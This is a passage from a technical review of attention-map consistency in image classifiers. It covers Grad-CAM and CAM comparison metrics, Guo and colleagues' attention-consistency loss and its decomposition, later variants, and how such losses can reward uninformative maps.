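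| Measure | Half strength | Cells swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared difference (lower is better) | 6.25 | 2 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.92 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.96 |
| Same strongest cell | yes | no |
| Overlap of cells above half the maximum | 1 | 1 |

The swapped map does better on squared difference, while the halved map does better on correlation and cosine similarity. Region overlap does not distinguish them. Which error is worse depends on what the map is for. In a CAM map, the average is the label's score, apart from the bias, so halving the map lowers the score from 3.5 to 1.75. Correlation does not detect the halving, and neither does squared difference if each map is first scaled to its own maximum, as is usual for display. The swapped map leaves the score at 3.5 but puts the strongest evidence in the wrong place.

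Cosine similarity can be high even when two maps highlight different regions, if the maps have no negative values, as with Grad-CAM. The maps (5, 4 / 4, 4) and (4, 4 / 4, 5) peak in opposite corners, yet their cosine similarity is 0.99 because the shared background dominates. Pearson correlation subtracts each map's mean first and gives −0.33. The cosine similarity of 0.84 that Wang and Wang reported for Grad-CAM on an ordinary ResNet is therefore not comparable with a correlation of 0.84.

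Overlap measures depend on how many of the top values they compare. Besides correlations, Tětková and Hansen compared the 1,000 most important pixels of each map, about 2 per cent of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, use the top 100 of 150,528 values, counting three colour channels per pixel. A single cell of ResNet50's 7 by 7 grid covers 1,024 pixels, so for a Grad-CAM map, comparing the top 100 values tests little more than the exact position of the highest peak.

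Such disagreements also occur with real maps. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared maps from three chest X-ray networks before and after fine-tuning, on 2,430 images that all three classified correctly both times. The X-rays did not change, so the study did not test equivariance, but the problem of comparing two maps is the same. LayerCAM, one of their two attribution methods, weights every cell by its own gradient instead of averaging the gradients over a channel.

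| Network | LayerCAM, region overlap | LayerCAM, correlation | Grad-CAM++, region overlap | Grad-CAM++, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.386 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.506 |

With both attribution methods, ranking the networks by correlation exactly reverses their ranking by region overlap. Elangovan and Ting use overlap as their main measure and find that the most stable network depends on the attribution method, and that ResNet50V2 does badly with both. By correlation, ResNet50V2 is the most stable with both. The low threshold for region overlap probably contributes to the disagreement. A cell counts as part of the region if it reaches 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so two broad maps can overlap well even when their shading differs.

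### Movement, resampling and borders

Some of the measured difference comes from resampling rather than from the classifier, because interpolation blurs a map. Blurring changes fine-grained maps the most. Shifting the row (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) by half a step turns every value into 0.5, which erases the pattern. The same shift turns the smooth row (0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0) into (0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5), which still has a hump in the middle.

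Gradient maps are grainy and enlarged Grad-CAM maps are smooth, so resampling alone will make gradient maps look less consistent. This could explain part of the low scores for gradients under rotation and rescaling in Tětková and Hansen's table. It can't explain all of the instability, because plain gradients also scored only 0.35 to 0.47 under colour changes, which involve no resampling. One could estimate the effect of resampling by rotating a map, rotating it back and correlating the result with the original, but Tětková and Hansen report no such control.

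*Noise Stability and Rotational Equivariance of Image-Induced Hamiltonian Spectra* (2026) suggests how large the effect of the pixel grid can be, though it tests a method for outlining objects rather than a classifier. It measures how much of two outlines fails to overlap. This mismatch was exactly zero for quarter turns, which only rearrange pixels. Near 45 degrees it reached 0.256 in a version designed to treat all directions alike, and 0.371 in a less symmetric one. So even a method with the right symmetry built in can appear to fail at intermediate angles. *SEIS* (2026) likewise notes that networks with guaranteed equivariance often lose some of it on finite grids.

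Rotating a square photograph by 15 degrees leaves about 10 per cent of the frame empty and cuts off the same amount of the picture. Tětková and Hansen filled the gaps with black and compared the maps only where both showed part of the original photograph. This excludes the black corners from the comparison, but they are still part of the network's input and could affect the map elsewhere. In preliminary experiments, other ways of filling the gaps made a negligible difference.

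Ordinary convolutional layers still fail to follow rotations, even with these precautions. *GMR-Conv* (2025) compares a ResNet-18 with a version that uses rotation-equivariant filters. The test rotates an image to 12 angles, turns the resulting feature maps back, and hides everything outside a central circle. The ordinary network's features changed with the angle. The equivariant version's features were much more uniform, and the remaining variation repeated every 90 degrees, as expected from a square grid.

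Flips and quarter turns of square images are the cleanest test because they need no interpolation or padding. *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection* finds that an ordinary detector loses performance even under quarter turns, so lost image information cannot be the only reason rotations cause problems. That result concerns outputs rather than attention maps. For maps, Jiao and colleagues report an overlap of only 0.14 between the regions highlighted for a ViT-B/16 before and after a flip, on a measure that also penalises large regions.

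### Newer networks and medical images

The largest recent benchmark of geometric changes is also the hardest to interpret. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar ran Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and LIME on three convolutional networks and ViT-B/16. (LIME hides parts of the image at random and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions.) They discarded every pair in which the predicted class changed. Their score is the mean of SSIM, a rank correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the overlap of the top 100 values. The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* gives these results on ImageNet:

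| Method and change | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, 15-degree rotation | 0.726 | 0.761 | 0.779 | 0.762 |
| Grad-CAM, added noise | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.897 | 0.822 |
| Integrated gradients, 15-degree rotation | 0.471 | 0.466 | 0.483 | 0.497 |
| Integrated gradients, added noise | 0.642 | 0.642 | 0.613 | 0.768 |

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that geometric changes expose much greater instability than photometric ones. However, in their formulas they compare the original map directly with the map of the rotated picture, without first rotating either map to align them. A perfectly equivariant map would therefore be penalised for rotating with the picture. Grad-CAM scores better than integrated gradients, but this doesn't prove that it is equivariant, because a broad highlight near the centre barely moves under a 15-degree rotation.

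Their shift scores are best ignored, because they seem likely to reflect an error in the processing or the reporting. They report that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the ImageNet photographs kept their predicted class after a shift of 20 pixels, whereas 36 to 68 per cent did after the rotation. Networks this fragile would be very hard to reconcile with Tětková and Hansen, whose ResNet50 lost only about a tenth of its probability under shifts of up to 13 pixels. The counts also conflict, since fewer than 0.1 per cent of 40,000 photographs is fewer than 40, yet the paper states that every condition retained at least 553 pairs.

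Grad-CAM is more stable on some transformers than on others. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (*Does Explainability Transfer?*, 2026) made small changes to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, without moving anything in them, and recorded the largest change in the map.

| Network | Grad-CAM's largest change |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.273 |
| Swin-B | 0.204 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.182 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.939 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 1.194 |
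| EfficientViT-B2 | 1.700 |

Swin-B and PVT-v2 build up a coarse grid of features in stages, much as ResNet-50 does, and their maps are slightly more stable than ResNet-50's. ViT-B/16 has the worst value here, although it had the best average COSE score for Grad-CAM. Both results can hold because changes in the maps can also raise the COSE score. Grad-CAM also needs an adjustment on ViT-B/16. The model classifies using only a special summary token, so the final grid of patches receives no gradient, and Nishankar and colleagues had to take the map from an earlier point in the last block.

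Maps are much steadier in some narrow tasks. In *AgroXAI*, a system that recognises plant diseases, the prediction stayed the same under 97.5 per cent of the image transformations tested. The Grad-CAM++ maps had a mean correlation of 0.974 and a region overlap of 0.861.

Measurements on medical images are scarcer. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes consistency as the first of four criteria for judging the explanations that medical devices give. The team demonstrated it on synthetic mammograms with a lesion-detection network and two relatives of CAM, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM. When they rotated the image or changed the radiation dose, the detector's accuracy remained stable, but all three measures of the maps' consistency (SSIM, squared error and region overlap) fluctuated notably. The rotations reached 50 degrees,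 well beyond the small patient movements that the criterion is meant to cover.

Even studies that aim to make medical classifiers' maps consistent may not report how consistent they are. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* trains a brain-scan classifier with a loss that rewards matching maps and shows examples of transformed scans, but does not measure how well the maps match.

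## Two-branch training and the attention-consistency loss

Training on flipped or rotated copies teaches a network to score them correctly but leaves the attention map behind each score largely unconstrained. Guo and colleagues therefore put the equivariance condition, T(g(I)) = g(T(I)), into the training objective. Their network processes both the original and a transformed version of every training image, and a penalty grows with the difference between the two sets of attention maps. They hoped to improve both classification and the maps, and most of their experiments measure classification.

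The consistency penalty needs only the labels that the dataset already has. Training the network on hand-drawn regions instead would take a lot of labour for a large training set, and annotators may not agree on the region for a label such as "Age between 18 and 60".

To show that good maps go with good classification, Guo and colleagues display the map for "sunglasses" at five points during training. In a picture with sunglasses, the label's presence score rises from 0.18 to 0.95 as the map comes to highlight the face. In a picture without them, the presence score falls from 0.22 to 0.004. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the average of a CAM map is the label's score, apart from the bias. The first map therefore had to grow stronger on average and the second weaker, regardless of where the highlights fell.

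### One network, used twice

A training step with a flip goes as follows:

1. Pass the image and its flipped copy through the same convolutional layers. The two branches share all their weights, so they are really one network applied to two inputs.
2. Pool the feature maps of each branch, score every label, and compute the classification loss.
3. Compute a CAM map for every label in both branches, including the labels that are absent from the picture.
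4. Flip the maps of the original image, subtract the maps of the flipped copy, and average the squared differences.
5. Add the two losses and adjust the weights to reduce the sum.

With N images, L labels and maps of H by W cells, the attention-consistency loss is

ℓ_a = (1/NLHW) Σ_i Σ_j Σ_m,n [T(M_ij)(m,n) − M′_ij(m,n)]²,

where M_ij is the map of image i for label j and M′_ij is the corresponding map of the transformed copy. (Guo and colleagues describe the loss as a mean squared difference, although their printed formula leaves out the square.) The total is

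ℓ = ℓ_c + λ ℓ_a.

The classification loss ℓ_c treats every label as a separate yes-or-no question and gives more weight to the rarer answer. λ sets the balance between this loss and the consistency loss, and Guo and colleagues set it to 1. To train with two transforms at once, they add the two consistency losses. At test time they use only one branch, so the classifier needs no more computation than an ordinary one.

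Rescaling needs an extra step because the two maps have different sizes. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a map of 7 by 7 cells, while the same image shrunk to 192 by 192 gives 6 by 6. Guo and colleagues enlarge both maps to 42 by 42, the smallest size into which both fit evenly.

### The flip loss contains a label loss

For a flip, the attention-consistency loss splits exactly into a part that compares the two label scores and a part that compares the spatial patterns. Take one image and one label. Let D(m,n) be the difference at one cell between the flipped map of the original and the map of the flipped copy, and let s and s′ be the label's scores for the two images. Flipping a map only rearranges its cells, so its average stays the same. That average is the score minus the bias b, so the average of D is

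D̄ = (s − b) − (s′ − b) = s − s′.

The mean of the squares of any set of numbers equals the square of their mean plus their variance. Therefore

(1/HW) Σ_m,n D² = (s − s′)² + (1/HW) Σ_m,n (D − D̄)².

The first term on the right is a label-consistency loss, which is zero when the network gives the label the same score in both images. The second term is purely spatial and is zero when the two maps are identical or differ only by a constant added to every cell.

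Suppose the toy map (4, 0 / 0, 0) should become (0, 4 / 0, 0) after a flip. The table shows how the loss splits for four maps the network might produce from the flipped image.

| Map of the flipped image | Loss | Label term | Spatial term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4 / 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 0 / 0, 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 0, 2 / 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1, 5 / 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Comparing predictions cannot detect the failure in the second row. In the last row, the pattern is perfect and the whole loss comes from the labels.

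The same identity holds for quarter turns, which also only rearrange cells. It holds approximately for rescaling, since enlarging a map to 42 by 42 nearly preserves its average. It generally fails for shifts, because some cells leave the frame and others enter it.

A network trained with the flip loss is thus also trained, at full weight, to give both images the same scores. Any benefit it shows over plain augmentation could come from either term. (The spatial term also vanishes when both maps are flat, a loophole that the next section takes up.)

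### Accuracy on WIDER Attribute

The main dataset was WIDER Attribute, which contains photographs with boxes around 57,524 people and 14 labels for each person, such as "hat", "jeans" and "long hair". Guo and colleagues trained on 28,345 of these people and tested on the other 29,179. They report mean average precision, which is the mean of the average precisions for the 14 labels. A label's average precision is computed by ranking all test images by their scores for that label, and is 100 per cent if every image with the label ranks above every image without it.

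Plain ResNet50, without augmentation, reached 83.4 per cent. The next table gives the results with transformed copies.

| Transform | Augmentation only | With attention-consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by 32 pixels | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| Quarter turn | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| Shrinking to 192 by 192 | 83.9 | 85.6 |
| Horizontal flip | 84.2 | 86.3 |
| Flip and shrinking | not given | 86.8 |

The comparison within each row is fair. Guo, Zheng and colleagues explain in their *Supplementary Materials* (2019) that the networks in the middle column are the same two-branch networks with the attention loss removed. These networks were trained on the same transformed images, so the flip loss is responsible for the difference between 84.2 and 86.3. However, each figure is a single result, with no measure of how much it would vary between training runs.

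Quarter turns slightly reduce accuracy when used only as augmentation, but raise it when combined with the attention loss. Vertical flips combined with the loss also raise accuracy, to 84.9 per cent. The loss probably acts as a regulariser, making it harder for the network to fit accidental features of its training set. The gain is unlikely to come from preparing the network for turned or inverted people, since few people in the test photographs can be lying on their side or standing on their head.

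The supplement also shows that the improvement does not depend on one particular setting. With the flip loss, accuracy was 86.3 per cent at λ = 1 and λ = 2, but fell to 85.3 at 0.1 and 85.0 at 20. Replacing the classification loss with another common one gave almost the same improvement, from 83.5 to 86.2. With the scaling loss, enlarging the second image from 160 by 160 pixels to 256 by 256 raised accuracy from 85.2 per cent to 86.1. But Guo and colleagues used 192 by 192 in their main experiments, because a copy larger than the original might have improved accuracy just by giving the network more detail.

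The benefit varied by label. Compared with flip augmentation, the flip loss raised the average precision for "t-shirt" from 76.8 to 81.0 per cent and for "face mask" from 77.2 to 80.5, but for "hat" only from 94.4 to 95.1. Labels that the plain network already recognised well had little room to improve. A deeper network, ResNet101, improved from 84.8 to 87.1 per cent with the flip loss and to 87.5 with flip and scale together.

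### Why shifts gave so little

Adding the shift loss to augmentation raised ResNet50's score by only 0.2 points. With ResNet101 it gave 84.6 per cent, slightly less than the plain network's 84.8. Guo and colleagues explain that convolution and pooling already make most networks invariant to shifts, and that the baseline's attention maps already move with the shifted image. But they measured the maps' inconsistency only for flips and scaling, so they did not check the claim about the baseline's maps directly.

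The experiment used a 32-pixel shift, which, border effects aside, is the smallest for which ResNet50's architecture already guarantees a matching map. It therefore shows that the loss adds little where the network is already equivariant, but not whether the loss would help with shifts that lack this guarantee.

### Everyday objects and pedestrians

MS-COCO contains photographs of everyday scenes with 80 object labels. On this benchmark, ResNet101 went from 74.9 per cent mean average precision to 76.8 with the scaling loss, 77.3 with the flip loss and 77.5 with both. The best earlier method in the comparison had 77.1.

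The 2.6-point gain on MS-COCO is not comparable with the 2.1-point gain for flips on WIDER, because the MS-COCO baseline had no augmentation. Guo and colleagues list no network trained on flipped and shrunken copies without the attention loss, so part of the gain may come from the extra copies rather than the loss. Another team's ResNet101, trained with mirrored images and various crops, had reached 75.2 per cent.

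PA-100K is a set of 100,000 pedestrian images with 26 labels. The F1-score on it, which combines precision (how many of the predicted labels are correct) with recall (how many of the correct labels the network finds), rose from 85.86 for plain ResNet50 to 86.86 with scaling, 87.58 with flips and 87.59 with both. The previous record was 82.53. Plain ResNet50 exceeded that by 3.3 points, so most of the lead over earlier work came from the choice of network. The scaling loss improved the F1-score but reduced mean accuracy from 78.12 to 77.46 per cent.

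### How much of the gain comes from attention

Guo and colleagues also trained one network to give matching label predictions under flips and another to give matching feature maps in the last convolutional layer. All the figures below are for ResNet50 on WIDER.

| Training | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No flips | 83.4 |
| Flips as augmentation | 84.2 |
| Flips, consistent feature maps | 85.1 |
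| Flips, consistent labels | 85.4 |
| Flips, consistent attention maps | 86.3 |

The attention loss improves on augmentation by 2.1 points. Label consistency alone accounts for 1.2 of them, which leaves 0.9 points, or 43 per cent, for agreement between the attention maps. Augmentation itself adds 0.8 points over a network that never saw a flipped image, so the total gain over that network is 2.9 points.

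If the label-level loss was the squared difference of the scores, it was exactly the first term of the decomposition, and the spatial term contributed the 0.9 points. If it compared the scores after the sigmoid, the split is less exact. The weights of the losses also matter, since with λ at 0.1 the attention loss gives 85.3 per cent, no better than label consistency. Separating the two contributions fairly would require tuning each loss separately and repeating the training several times, so the 0.9 points are only a rough estimate.

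Feature consistency, which did worst of the three, is a much stricter requirement than the other two. A network with perfectly consistent feature maps would also have consistent attention maps and labels, but ResNet50 has 2,048 feature maps of 49 cells, so 100,352 values must match for each image, compared with 686 for the 14 attention maps and 14 for the label scores. Feature consistency also penalises harmless arrangements, such as the pair of edge detectors described earlier, which can trade places under a flip without changing the attention map. A network trained with this penalty may have to give up useful detectors of that kind.

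Training with the loss greatly reduced the inconsistency it measures. On the WIDER test set, ℓ_a under flips was 93.23 for plain ResNet50 and 2.85 for the network trained with flip and scale. Under scaling, it fell from 64.34 to 0.74. Taking the square roots of the flip values, we find that a typical cell was off by about 9.7 in the plain network and 1.7 in the trained one. For comparison, a map whose average is 3 gives a presence score of about 0.95 if the bias is zero.

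Nearly all of the plain network's inconsistency must have been spatial. For the label term alone to reach 93, a flip would have to change a typical score by almost 10, enough to move a label from almost certainly absent to almost certainly present, and ordinary classifiers are far more stable than that. Yet label consistency, which addresses only the small non-spatial part, produced more than half of the improvement over augmentation. The amount of inconsistency a loss removes is evidently a poor predictor of how much accuracy it adds.

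We cannot tell how much of the drop in ℓ_a would have come from augmentation alone, because the plain network trained without flipped or shrunken copies and Guo and colleagues give no figure for one trained with them. The loss also depends on the strength of the maps, not only their alignment, so halving every value in both maps divides it by four.

### Later versions of the loss

Later papers applied the loss to other classifiers in several forms. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-scale Attention Consistency for Multi-label Image Classification*, sent an image and its mirror image through a single ResNet with extra attention modules. They compared the heatmaps at several scales instead of only at the last layer, and tested the network on WIDER. *Visual Attention Consistency for Human Attribute Recognition*, a journal article by Guo, Fan and Wang (2022), focuses on labels of the kind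 found in WIDER and PA-100K.

*Spatial Consistency Loss for Training Multi-Label Classifiers from Single-Label Annotations* (2022) addresses a different problem, in which each training picture contains several objects but annotators have labelled only one. The method applies the final layer before pooling, as CAM does, to obtain a score map for each label. It records how augmentation has cropped or flipped each picture, so that it can penalise score maps that disagree about the same part of the picture. Location thus provides information about the missing labels.

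### Erasing Attention Consistency and wrong labels

The largest reported gains come from training sets with many wrong labels. *Learn From All* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies facial expression recognition, where even people often disagree. A network can memorise a wrong label by relying on one part of the face. In one example, a surprised face is labelled "sad", and an earlier method for noisy labels memorised that label from the frown and ignored the open mouth. The researchers noticed that such a network may still recognise the true expression in the mirror image, so a mismatch between its responses to the two images can reveal that it has memorised a label.

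Their method, Erasing Attention Consistency, changes two-branch training in two ways. First, the classification loss applies only to the original image. The mirror image affects training only through the attention-consistency loss, so its wrong label never trains the network directly. Second, the method blanks out a random rectangle in the image before making the mirrored copy. The rectangle changes with each pass through the training set, which prevents the network from memorising matching maps. The researchers also gave the consistency loss a larger weight than Guo and colleagues did, setting λ to 5 for their main network, ResNet-18.

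To test the method, they replaced 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the training labels with wrong ones. At 30 per cent, the accuracies were:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Erasing Attention Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB (faces) | 75.50 | 84.42 |
| FERPlus (faces) | 79.77 | 85.44 |
| AffectNet (faces) | 52.16 | 58.91 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 49.70 | 60.59 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs) | 41.32 | 63.51 |

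On the face datasets, the method also beat the strongest earlier method in the comparison by 1.5 to 2.4 points. With ResNet-50 on RAF-DB, its advantage over ordinary training grew from 1.6 points with the original labels to 13.6 points with 30 per cent label noise. Part of this advantage may arise because Zhang and colleagues averaged accuracy on faces over the last five of 60 rounds of training, by which time an ordinary network has memorised nearly all the wrong labels. The gap would probably have been smaller if they had stopped training the ordinary network earlier.

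Removing one component at a time shows that flip consistency needs the other two. These results are for RAF-DB with 30 per cent wrong labels:

| Components | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.50 |
| Erasing, classification of originals only | 78.10 |
| Erasing, flip consistency, classification of both copies | 78.29 |
| Flip consistency, classification of originals only | 76.26 |
| All three | 84.42 |

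The third row is essentially the scheme of Guo and colleagues with erasing added, and it does only 0.2 points better than erasing without the consistency loss. When both branches are trained on the wrong label, the network can memorise it for both images and highlight matching regions in the two maps, which leaves the consistency loss nothing to correct. The loss helped once the mirror image was not trained on the wrong label and could serve as a check on the original.

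The choice of transform also mattered. Replacing the flip with rotation reduced accuracy from 84.42 to 78.23 per cent, and replacing it with scaling reduced it to 82.01 per cent. Zhang and colleagues point out that the test faces are mostly frontal and of similar size, so rotation and scaling are less useful.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full attention loss with no consistency loss, so their ablation does not separate the effect of the attention maps from that of the labels. If a network scores a face as "sad" and its mirror image as "surprised", the label term of the flip loss is already large, and a penalty on the scores alone would discourage the network from memorising the label. We therefore don't know how much of the 6.3-point gain depends on location in the attention maps.

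### Other things called attention consistency

Several methods with similar names require agreement between other pairs of maps. *Spatial and Semantic Consistency Regularizations for Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2021) compares images of different pedestrians. If two people both wear hats, the maps for "hat" should highlight similar positions, because pedestrian pictures have much the same layout. Unlike equivariance, this condition assumes something about where hats appear.

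Another kind of consistency compares maps from different layers of one network for the same image. Xu and colleagues' multi-scale method combines this with consistency under flips. A third kind compares maps from different explanation methods. *ATCON* (Mirzazadeh, Dubost and colleagues, 2022) trains a network so that Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop highlight similar regions of the same untransformed image.

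The method computes a Grad-CAM map and a Guided Backprop map, turns the Guided Backprop map into a soft mask, and multiplies the image by it. It then runs the masked image through the network and computes a second Grad-CAM map. It compares the two Grad-CAM maps, instead of subtracting one method's map from the other's, because Guided Backprop gives a much finer map than Grad-CAM. If the two methods agree, masking should leave the important regions visible and the second Grad-CAM map should resemble the first. Training maximises the Pearson correlation between these two maps. It needs no labels, but works best as a final stage after ordinary training, when the network already has reasonable features.

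On PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 object labels, this helped only when there were very few training images.

| Training images per class | ResNet50, F1 | With consistency across layers | With ATCON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 41.2 |
| 4 | 46.9 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| 8 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.5 |
| 16 | 68.3 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 135 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 77.3 |

Mirzazadeh and colleagues found a larger effect on short videos of hospital patients, in which the network had to recognise events such as chewing or rocking. With 16 clips per class and a self-supervised first stage of training, ATCON raised the mean F1-score from 23.1 to 29.7. But the whole dataset had only 116 clips per class, and the confidence intervals overlap.

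None of these kinds of agreement implies equivariance. In the toy network, whose map stays at (4, 0 / 0, 0) when the image flips, Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop could both highlight the top left corner before and after the flip. They would agree perfectly but fail the flip test, and the same could happen with maps from two layers. Conversely, two methods could each follow every flip while highlighting different parts of the object. A claim that a network has consistent attention therefore means little unless it specifies which maps agree.

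### Multi-label classification in 2026

Later methods have surpassed the accuracy records that Guo and colleagues set in 2019. *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods that followed and classes attention consistency as a form of data augmentation. It also lists G-CAM, a later version that adds a graph of the labels that tend to occur together. Classing the loss as augmentation slightly understates its contribution, since the WIDER experiments show a clear gain over augmentation with the same images, although agreement between labels supplied much of that gain.

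The survey describes a broader change in how classifiers represent an image. The networks of Guo and colleagues pool their features into a single vector and use it to score every label. According to Zhu and colleagues, methods that build a separate representation for each label now dominate and consistently do better. They think a single vector does worse because it creates a conflict in training. Pictures of a cat alone and a dog alone push the weights for the two labels apart, but the vector for a picture of both animals has to score highly for both labels, which pulls the weights together.

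Many of the newer classifiers use maps much like CAM to build these separate representations. They compute a map for each label, turn it into weights that sum to 1 over all positions, and take the weighted average of the features. Others get the weights from a transformer. In such classifiers the map helps to determine the score, whereas the networks of Guo and colleagues can compute the score without forming a map. The identity behind the flip decomposition no longer holds, because the score is not the plain average of a CAM map.

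Current systems also draw on much more than labelled images. Many use CLIP, a model trained on a vast number of captioned images, to relate the contents of an image to label names. Some use large language models to write descriptions that help distinguish similar objects, and some learn to recognise labels from text, without manually labelled images.

Small objects remain a major weakness. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on MS-COCO, eight typical methods all had trouble with objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, the area that one cell of a ResNet50 map covers. Context also still leads classifiers to predict an absent object because objects that usually appear with it are present, and to miss objects in unusual surroundings. To address this, the survey recommends training and testing classifiers on pictures in which the object stays the same while the background changes. A flip changes neither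 the object nor the things that usually appear with it, so the attention-consistency loss does not directly train a network to tell them apart.

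## How a consistency loss can reward uninformative maps

An attention-consistency loss compares two maps only with each other, so it can fall to zero even if neither map marks the evidence for the label. In the toy example, the map (4, 0 / 0, 0) gives the label a score of 1. The uniform map (1, 1 / 1, 1) has the same average and therefore gives the same score, but it is unchanged by every flip, so its consistency loss is zero. A network has collapsed if it satisfies the loss with uninformative maps like this one.

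With CAM, the classification loss constrains only the map's average, so it does not prevent collapse to a map with the same value in every cell. The architecture doesn't prevent this either, because each cell draws on so much of the image that all of them can hold much the same evidence for "jeans" wherever the legs are. A collapsed map's values would still differ between labels and between pictures, as correct classification requires.

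If the loss uses a single transform, a map can satisfy it without being uniform. A horizontal flip leaves any left-right symmetrical map unchanged, including (2, 2 / 0, 0), which also averages 1. If the loss covers all flips and quarter turns, only uniform maps remain unchanged on a 2 by 2 grid. Larger grids allow non-uniform maps too. On a 3 by 3 grid, a map with 9 in the centre and 0 everywhere else averages 1 and remains unchanged under all these transforms.

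*On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) uses a smooth round blob in the middle of the frame, identical for every picture, as a baseline for methods that locate objects. Because the blob is round and centred, rotating it by any angle leaves it unchanged. It can look like a good explanation because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Shifts and off-centre crops reveal the problem, since the blob stays in the centre when it should move with the image. They don't reveal a uniform map, because any crop of it, enlarged to full size, is the same uniform map.

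### Flattening a misplaced map

The loss also falls if a map becomes only partly uniform. Suppose the toy network still highlights the top left corner after a flip, but every cell's deviation from the average of 1 shrinks to a fraction c of its former size. The spatial part of the squared-difference loss then shrinks to c² times its former value.

| Deviations kept | Map of the image and of its flipped copy | Loss | Correlation with the expected map |
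|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4, 0 / 0, 0 | 8 | −0.33 |
| 50% | 2.5, 0.5 / 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | −0.33 |
| 10% | 1.3, 0.9 / 0.9, 0.9 | 0.08 | −0.33 |
| 0% | 1, 1 / 1, 1 | 0 | undefined |

The loss falls by 99 per cent between the first row and the third, even though the label's score stays at 1 and the map's peak stays in the wrong corner. The maps in those two rows look identical when each is scaled to its own range for display.

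So the raw loss can fall without any improvement in alignment. Guo and colleagues measured a large drop in the flip loss, which better alignment would explain. But equally misaligned maps would produce the same drop if their deviations had shrunk to about 17 per cent of their former size.

### Contrasting a map with those of other images

*Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning* (Pillai, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2021) requires a map to be specific to its image as well as consistent. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two versions of one picture similarly and different pictures differently, and the paper's method, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency, applies the same idea to heatmaps.

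Take a batch of n images and give each image x_j its own random transform T_j, a combination of rescaling, cropping and flipping. Write q_i for T_i(g(x_i)), the transformed map of the original image, and p_j for g(T_j(x_j)), the map of a transformed image. The loss for image i is

L_i = −log [ exp(sim(q_i, p_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(q_i, p_j)/τ) ].

- sim is cosine similarity, which lies between 0 and 1 for Grad-CAM maps.
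- The numerator contains only the positive pair, q_i and p_i, which would be identical if the map were equivariant.
- The denominator contains the positive pair and n − 1 negative pairs, which match q_i with the maps of the other images.
- τ, the temperature, sets how strongly differences in similarity count. Pillai and colleagues use 0.5.

Both maps in the positive pair refer to the class the network predicts for the untransformed image, so the consistency loss needs no labels. Training minimises the classification loss plus λ times the sum of the L_i over the batch.

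In a small example with three images, A, B and C, A's transformed map is (0, 4 / 0, 0). If the map computed from the transformed A is (0, 4 / 0, 3), the positive similarity is 16 / (4 × 5) = 0.8. If B's map is (4, 3 / 0, 0) and C's is (4, 0 / 0, 0), the negative similarities are 0.6 and 0. Dividing by τ = 0.5 gives exponents of 1.6, 1.2 and 0, so the loss is −log[4.95 / (4.95 + 3.32 + 1)] = 0.63.

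| Case | Similarity to A, B, C | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 0.63 |
| A's maps match exactly | 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.46 |
| A's maps match and B's map moves away | 1, 0, 0 | 0.24 |
| All maps uniform | 1, 1, 1 | 1.10 |

Uniform maps are perfectly equivariant but have the highest loss in the table, log 3. In a batch of n images, their loss is log n no matter how well the positive pair matches.

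The third row shows a side effect of the negatives. A's maps already matched, but the loss still fell when B's map moved away from them. Two photographs with a dog in the middle ought to have similar maps, but the loss pushes them apart, and the network can lower it by shrinking each highlight to a small part of the dog. Pillai and colleagues welcome this because they think an explanation should mark the most discriminative part of an object rather than all of it. In their example of a red-headed woodpecker, the new network's map covers only the head, whereas the ordinary network's map covers the bird.

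They also measured the loss on the ImageNet validation set, in batches of 32. Uniform maps would score log 32, or 3.47, and the lowest possible value is 1.65. An ordinary ResNet50 scored 3.15 and one trained with the method scored 2.64. If all the negatives were equally similar to the query, the positive pair's cosine similarity would exceed theirs by 0.16 in the ordinary network and 0.43 in the one trained with the method. We cannot tell from the loss how much of this improvement came from better alignment and how much from more distinctive maps.

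### The Content Heatmap score

To measure whether the maps fell on the object, Pillai and colleagues used the Content Heatmap score, which Pillai and Pirsiavash had introduced. It is the share of a map's total weight that lies inside the object's annotated box or outline. With h(p) for the map's value at pixel p and B for the annotated area,

CH = 100 · Σ_{p in B} h(p) / Σ_p h(p).

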